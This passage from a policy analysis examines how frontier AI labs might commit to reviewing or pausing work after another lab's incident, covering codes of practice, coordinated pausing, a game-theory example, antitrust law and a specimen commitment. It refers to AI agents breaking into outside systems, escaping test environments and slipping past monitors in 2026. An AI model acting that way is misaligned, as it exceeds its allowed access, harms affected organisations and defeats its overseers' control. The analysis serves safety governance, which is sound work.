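
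OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under the code, each company makes the first judgment about whether another lab's model is similar to its own and how worrying the incident is. Google could have decided in July that its test environments were secure, so OpenAI's accident gave it no reason to reassess anything. It could also have carried out a full assessment that the public never heard about.

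The Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying law in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. A company can withdraw from the code, but it would then have to show that it meets the law in some other way.

### Calls for a common pace

Most of the proposals that followed the summer's incidents aimed to slow the whole field, whether or not a lab had just had an accident. One was an open letter asking the US government to help slow AI development. By July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, it had 1,134 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, about a quarter of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Employees can't commit their employers to anything, but so many signatures show that support for slowing down came from inside the companies as well as from outside critics.

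In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared safety bars, which would hold every lab to the same standard at all times. An accident at one lab could be a reason to raise that standard for all of them.

Amodei's essay of September 12 was more detailed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that labs had to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that risk prevention could keep up. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes three parts to his plan:

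- Each lab would give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops.
- The labs would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from the governments of democratic countries.
- Those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, from a ban on obviously dangerous uses to a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

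Anthropic committed to the first part immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Embedded evaluators could make it much harder for a lab to ignore a competitor's accident. The day after a disclosure, an evaluator with a company laptop could ask whether the lab had the same weakness and see whether anyone checked. By comparison, the METR and Redwood investigators had six days at OpenAI. Even with embedded evaluators, the lab would still decide whether to stop.

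The other chief executives gave general endorsements. Berkowitz reports that Hassabis, for example, wrote that the details still needed to be worked out. None of the replies committed a lab to a particular step after an incident at another lab.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and listed what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses five of those principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and pacing the frontier. A law based on them could slow every lab at once, but none of the five specifically requires a lab to respond to another lab's accident.

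OpenAI earlier held that governments should set the pace, but its position has shifted. By mid-September, Altman still welcomed federal standards but said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. A lab can clearly search its own transcripts without either, but it is less clear that labs can agree to halt together, since competitors jointly holding back their products can raise antitrust concerns.

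### Regulatory capture and China

On the night of Amodei's first essay, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic's six-week delay in November at least partly meets that challenge. The company lost time, and the delay placed no burden on smaller competitors. It doesn't settle Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, since a company can make a real sacrifice and still want rules that favor it.

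Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that the race among labs is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all. A general limit on the rate of progress could help whichever lab is ahead when the limit starts. A duty to check one's own systems after a competitor's accident is less open to this objection, because it burdens the leader as much as any other lab and ends when the check is finished.

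Amodei largely accepts the argument that American labs would give up their lead over China by slowing down. He wrote that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian ones, or Chinese projects "will pull ahead". If the lead is six to 12 months, a two-week pause would use up between 4% and 8% of it, and a search of old transcripts would use up almost none. The argument is therefore weak against one short pause but strong against a promise to pause after every incident. OpenAI alone admitted to dozens of incidents in 2026, and ten two-week pauses in a year could use up most of a six-month lead.

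China could also join in, in principle. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The channel might one day carry a warning from an American lab to a Chinese one, although the warning would have to pass through both governments. Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump said days later that he didn't want to cooperate too much, "because we're leading". The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) describes him turning down calls to go further.

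### Is any lab bound to act?

| | Tell others | Check oneself | Pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company safety policies | At most optional | Only for the company's own models | Only for the company's own models |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Yes, but voluntary | Permitted, not required | No |
| White House accord | Regular meetings on standards | Yes, but not because of another lab's incident | No |
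| California's SB 53 | A state office, not other labs | Not because of another lab's incident | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The state, not other labs | Not because of another lab's incident | No |
| European code of practice | The AI Office, not other labs | Yes, if an incident with a similar model casts doubt on the lab's own | Not because of another lab's incident |

No lab is bound to pause because of another's incident. Alaga and Schuett proposed a coordinated pausing scheme in 2023, but nothing like it is in force. Under the European code, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI may have to reassess their safety policies after another lab's incident, but only if they judge that it raises doubts about the safety of their own models. Meta has no such duty because it did not sign the code.

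A lab could make its promise more binding without any new law. California's SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. If a lab's framework included a promise to review its systems after another lab's incident, the state could probably enforce that promise. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, though, which is far less than a long training pause would cost. The lab could also remove the promise later, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

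## What would a workable commitment between AI labs have to specify?

An incident-triggered commitment is a company's promise to take a stated step, such as a review or a pause, if another company has an incident of a stated kind. Companies can easily make a vague commitment and then escape it. In a June 2026 essay, which Felstead (2026) discusses in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Researchers had proposed answers to some of these questions three years earlier.

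### Coordinated pausing

The scheme that Alaga and Schuett set out in *Coordinated pausing* in 2023 has five steps:

1. Labs or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws or designing biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, and publishes no related research.
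3. The other labs hear about the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards. Other labs make matching changes where they need to.
5. Labs resume only when they reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Labs would also restrict access to similar models they had already released, but they can't do this once people have downloaded the models. Alaga and Schuett leave two hard questions open: how badly a model must perform to fail, and how alike two models must be to count as similar.

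They describe four versions of the scheme.

| Version | Who enforces it | Main weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Labs can ignore it, or run the tests so that their models pass |
| A contract among labs | The other labs, through contractual penalties | Antitrust risk; a lab can pay the penalty and carry on |
| One auditor for all labs | The auditor | Labs may not want to give one organization so much power |
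| A legal requirement | A regulator | Laws take time, and labs may lobby to weaken them |

Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least. They think the law should eventually require pauses, but consider a shared auditor the most promising option until then. They suggested ARC Evals, which later became METR, for that role.

Alaga and Schuett also discuss how the scheme could backfire. A leading lab could fake a failed test to hold back its competitors, and a lab that had fallen behind might want a pause to catch up. Labs might keep improving their methods during a pause and make a sudden jump when it ended. If pauses followed tests that later looked harmless, people might stop taking warnings seriously. They think transparent testing and protection for whistleblowers would make faking riskier, because several teams would have to keep the secret.

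They considered the worry about China overblown, partly because they thought Chinese companies had less reason to build frontier models. That argument is much weaker now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that downloadable Chinese models are closing the gap. Their argument that a short pause wouldn't give China enough time to catch up holds up better.

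### When the trigger is an accident

In this scheme, the pause starts after a failed test rather than an accident. A failed test mainly shows what a model can do, but an accident may show that the controls around it don't work. The open internet connections that Anthropic found in July 2026 were dangerous with any model that was good enough at hacking, so a commitment that applied only to "similar models" could have missed them.

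When one lab's model fails a test, another lab can run the same test on its own model. But the cause of an accident may be unknown for weeks, so the other labs need to start by looking for it.

An accident is hard to fake, since a lab would have to harm someone and face the lawsuits. It may be easy to hide, though, because victims don't always notice the harm, as Anthropic's incidents showed. A commitment triggered by an accident also takes effect too late to protect the first victim, so it can only supplement tests.

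### Why two labs might both carry on

Axios describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they cooperated. According to The Decoder, the employees who signed the Pacing the Frontier letter made a similar point about the pressure not to slow down alone.

In this example, labs A and B might have the same fault as a third lab that has just had a serious accident. The numbers are invented, and amounts are in units of $100 million.

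- Pausing costs a lab 2.
- A lab that pauses alone also loses 4 to its rival.
- A second accident would cost each lab 30, whichever of them caused it.
- The chance of a second accident is 20% if neither pauses, 10% if one does and 2% if both do.

If both carry on, each expects to lose 20% of 30, or 6. If both pause, each loses 2 plus 2% of 30, or 2.6. If only A pauses, it loses 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, while B gains 4 and loses 3.

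| | B pauses | B carries on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pauses | −2.6 each | A −9, B +1 |
| A carries on | A +1, B −9 | −6 each |

A does better by carrying on whether B pauses (+1 instead of −2.6) or carries on (−6 instead of −9). The same is true for B, so both carry on and end up with −6, when they could have had −2.6 by both pausing. Similar reasoning may explain why, as Cravath (2026) reports, Anthropic stopped promising to delay risky work alone when it had no significant lead.

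Carrying on is worth at most 3.6, or $360 million, more than pausing, so both labs would pause if the penalty for breaking the agreement were higher than that. If an auditor caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed $720 million. Both figures are hundreds of times the maximum fine under California's SB 53.

Labs sometimes wouldn't need a penalty. Suppose a second accident would cost each lab 60, and a lab that paused alone would lose only 1 to its rival. Each lab would then get −12 if both carried on and −3.2 if both paused. If only one paused, it would get −9 and the other would get −5. Each lab would therefore do best to pause whatever the other did. Both changes are necessary, because with only one of them, a lab whose rival had paused would still prefer to carry on.

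Labs are more likely to keep a promise to pause if the pause is short and narrow, because rivals then have less time to take their customers. A promise to review is even easier to keep. If searching its old records cost a lab 0.1 and cut the chance of a second accident by one percentage point, the search would save the lab 0.3, so it should search even if its rival doesn't. The example leaves out that the lab may have to disclose what it finds, which might deter it from searching.

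### The clauses

The commitment first has to define the trigger and specify who declares it. Otherwise, labs can argue that an accident wasn't serious enough or that their own models are different, as the European code of practice allows them to. A concrete event, such as a model entering an outside computer system without permission, is harder to dispute. An independent auditor is probably the best judge. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, having labs scrutinize each other was one of the least popular ideas.

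The Frontier Model Forum says that overly broad reporting duties can bury important warnings and discourage labs from sharing early signs of trouble. It also warns against deadlines that assume a lab already knows the cause. A lab could meet a short deadline if its first report only had to describe what happened.

The worst result would be for labs to hide incidents, or avoid looking for them, to avoid stopping everyone's work. In the example, a lab that hides an incident avoids a pause that costs 2. If there is a one-in-four chance that the incident comes out anyway, the penalty for hiding it must exceed 8 for the lab to do better by reporting it. A lab that reports promptly should face no penalty under the agreement, although victims of the incident could still sue.

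A duty to review should come before any duty to pause, because otherwise a lab could stop for two weeks without looking for anything. The four Duchenne developers found their shared hazard by comparing cases, without needing a joint halt.

If a lab has to pause, the pause should cover the work that the suspected cause could affect. Unrelated work can then continue, and the lab can't meet the commitment by pausing something it had no plans to do. The scope may have to change as investigators learn more.

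A pause also needs a time limit, or it may drag on because nobody wants to take responsibility for ending it. But with only a time limit, a lab could wait for it to run out. The commitment also needs a condition for resuming, such as a repair that outside testers have tried and failed to defeat.

Verification guards against secret cheating. Lab A can't see whether lab B has stopped a training run, but an auditor with access to B's computing logs could. The auditor also has to check the right model. Alaga and Schuett point out that outsiders tested a different version of GPT-4 from the one OpenAI released. Labs might also choose lenient auditors. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, which would make that harder.

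Finally, the penalty for breaking a pause has to be large enough that a lab wouldn't simply pay it and carry on. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying it to revenue. They also suggest that cloud computing companies could cut off a lab that broke its pause, although this wouldn't work well against a lab that owned its data centers.

### Antitrust law

An agreement among competitors to stop work can look like a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on such agreements, prohibits those that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits and harms to competition. But courts treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, meaning regardless of the reasons for them. These usually include agreements to limit output, and Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as one.

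Safety may be a weak defense if a commitment between labs is challenged under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

Felstead thinks voluntary pausing carries little legal risk, because there is no agreement, while a contract among labs carries the most. Separate contracts with one auditor are easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products. The notices, checks and penalties that keep labs to a pause are also good evidence of an agreement.

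On September 18, 2026, four consumers who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable (ABC News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Their complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports. It treats Dario Amodei's September essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from the government, which the plaintiffs present as evidence that the companies knew the risk. The suit may fail, but it will make lawyers at every lab more careful about what executives say to one another, even in public.

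The government has not been encouraging. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He was giving his personal opinion, as Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, a Washington Monthly article, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse.

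Labs may not need an antitrust exemption. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one, but many wanted guidance. The Justice Department could, for example, issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One expert supported this but warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But a business review letter would not stop state attorneys general or customers from suing.

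European law raises similar problems. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts some that bring wider benefits. Companies usually have to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies. Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the American waiver Amodei wants has no European counterpart. Europe's top antitrust enforcer may also be hard to persuade, since Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports the enforcer's view that competition is part of the answer to AI's dangers.

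A law requiring labs to pause would largely solve the US antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but doesn't expect it soon. Until then, a duty to review is much safer legally than a duty to pause, because a lab that searches its own records doesn't withhold anything from customers.

### Labs that don't join

A lab outside the agreement could take customers from those that paused, and could also cause the next accident. Suppose that because of such a lab, a joint pause by A and B cut the chance of a second accident to 8% instead of 2%. A and B would then get −4.4 each, before counting customers lost to the outsider. Pausing would still leave them better off than −6 if those losses were less than 1.6 each.

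Members can't safely force outsiders to join. Alaga and Schuett advise members not to retaliate, because it would add to the antitrust risk. Members can keep pauses short and invite outsiders to share warnings, but neither would help much with a model that is already public, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

### When a pause is the wrong response

Pausing can stop the work that would reveal the problem. After the Hugging Face break-in, the obvious activity to halt was testing how well models could hack, but labs also use those tests to find out what their models can do. Safety research often needs capable models, and some of it makes them more capable, so a lab can't always stop capability work and continue safety research.

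Automatic pauses would also be expensive. If every incident led to a pause, ten incidents in a year would cost each lab 20 in the example's units. Suppose instead that each lab reviewed every incident first, at a cost of 0.1 per review, and paused only if it found a shared fault. If it found one after two of the ten incidents, it would spend 1 on reviews and 4 on pauses, for a total of 5. This leaves out any harm the fault causes before the review finds it.

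That omission matters most when the work itself is dangerous. If an agent could break into another company at any moment and the lab's monitors might not stop it, the lab should halt that work at once and search afterward. If the lab can block the agent's internet access, halting the work helps much less.

### A specimen commitment

A short version might read as follows. Each lab would sign it separately with the same auditor.

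1. An incident counts if any AI company's model enters an outside computer system without permission or escapes a test environment. The auditor declares it, on evidence from anyone, and may combine related incidents.
2. A lab that discovers an incident of its own tells the auditor and everyone affected within 72 hours. It may explain the cause later.
3. Within 14 days of a declaration, every lab searches its records for the suspected cause and close variants of it. It tells the auditor how many records it searched, how it searched them and what it found.
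4. A lab that finds the fault immediately stops the work exposed to it. A lab that can't rule out the fault by the deadline does the same. Other work may continue.
5. A lab may resume when it has fixed or ruled out the fault and outside testers have failed to reproduce it. The pause ends after 30 days unless the auditor gives written reasons for one 30-day extension.
6. The auditor may inspect records and computing logs. It publishes a summary of each lab's review within 60 days of the declaration.
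7. A lab that hides an incident, skips a review or breaks a pause pays up to 3% of its annual revenue. A lab that reports on time pays nothing.

The 3% matches the maximum fine that the European Union's AI Act sets for providers of general-purpose AI models. The other numbers are guesses that labs could adjust after using the commitment a few times.

Under clause 4, a lab pauses because of what it finds, or can't rule out, in its own systems, not just because another lab had an accident. This weakens the link between competitors that worries Felstead, though a court might still infer a single agreement from the separate contracts. Labs would be wise to ask the Justice Department for a review letter before signing.

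### How it would have worked in July 2026

| Date | What happened | What the commitment would have required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 16 | Hugging Face reported a break-in by an unidentified AI agent | A declaration by the auditor and a search by every lab |
| July 21 | OpenAI said its models were responsible | Earlier notice to the auditor, if OpenAI had known for more than 72 hours |
| July 23 | Anthropic began its review | A start up to a week earlier |
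| July 30 | Anthropic published its first findings | Results from every lab |
| August 12 | OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by this date | Notice to Australia by August 15, instead of September 10 |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run | A test by outsiders before any paused work resumed |

The commitment would have made the most difference at the labs that published nothing. Google DeepMind and xAI would have had to tell the auditor how many runs they had searched, and the public would have seen a summary by mid-September. Meta would have had to check its own tests as well as its partner's. When Anthropic traced its incidents to Irregular's tests, the auditor could have warned all of Irregular's customers at once.

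The 14-day deadline looks achievable, since Anthropic finished its first search in about a week. That search missed some runs, but an auditor who compared Anthropic's count with the computing logs might have noticed the omission before August.

OpenAI would have had to pause the work exposed to the fault, much as it did. Anthropic would have had to stop the affected hacking tests, but it could probably have continued some of the reinforcement learning it paused for several weeks. Google DeepMind and xAI would have paused only if they had found the fault or couldn't rule it out.

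The auditor would have been the weak point. METR and Redwood sent three people to study one lab. Checking five or more labs at once would take a much larger staff, with the technical skill to know where a lab's records might be incomplete. The outside testers in clause 5 might have found the gap that let an OpenAI agent reach a public chatbot in September, but only if they had thought to try that route.
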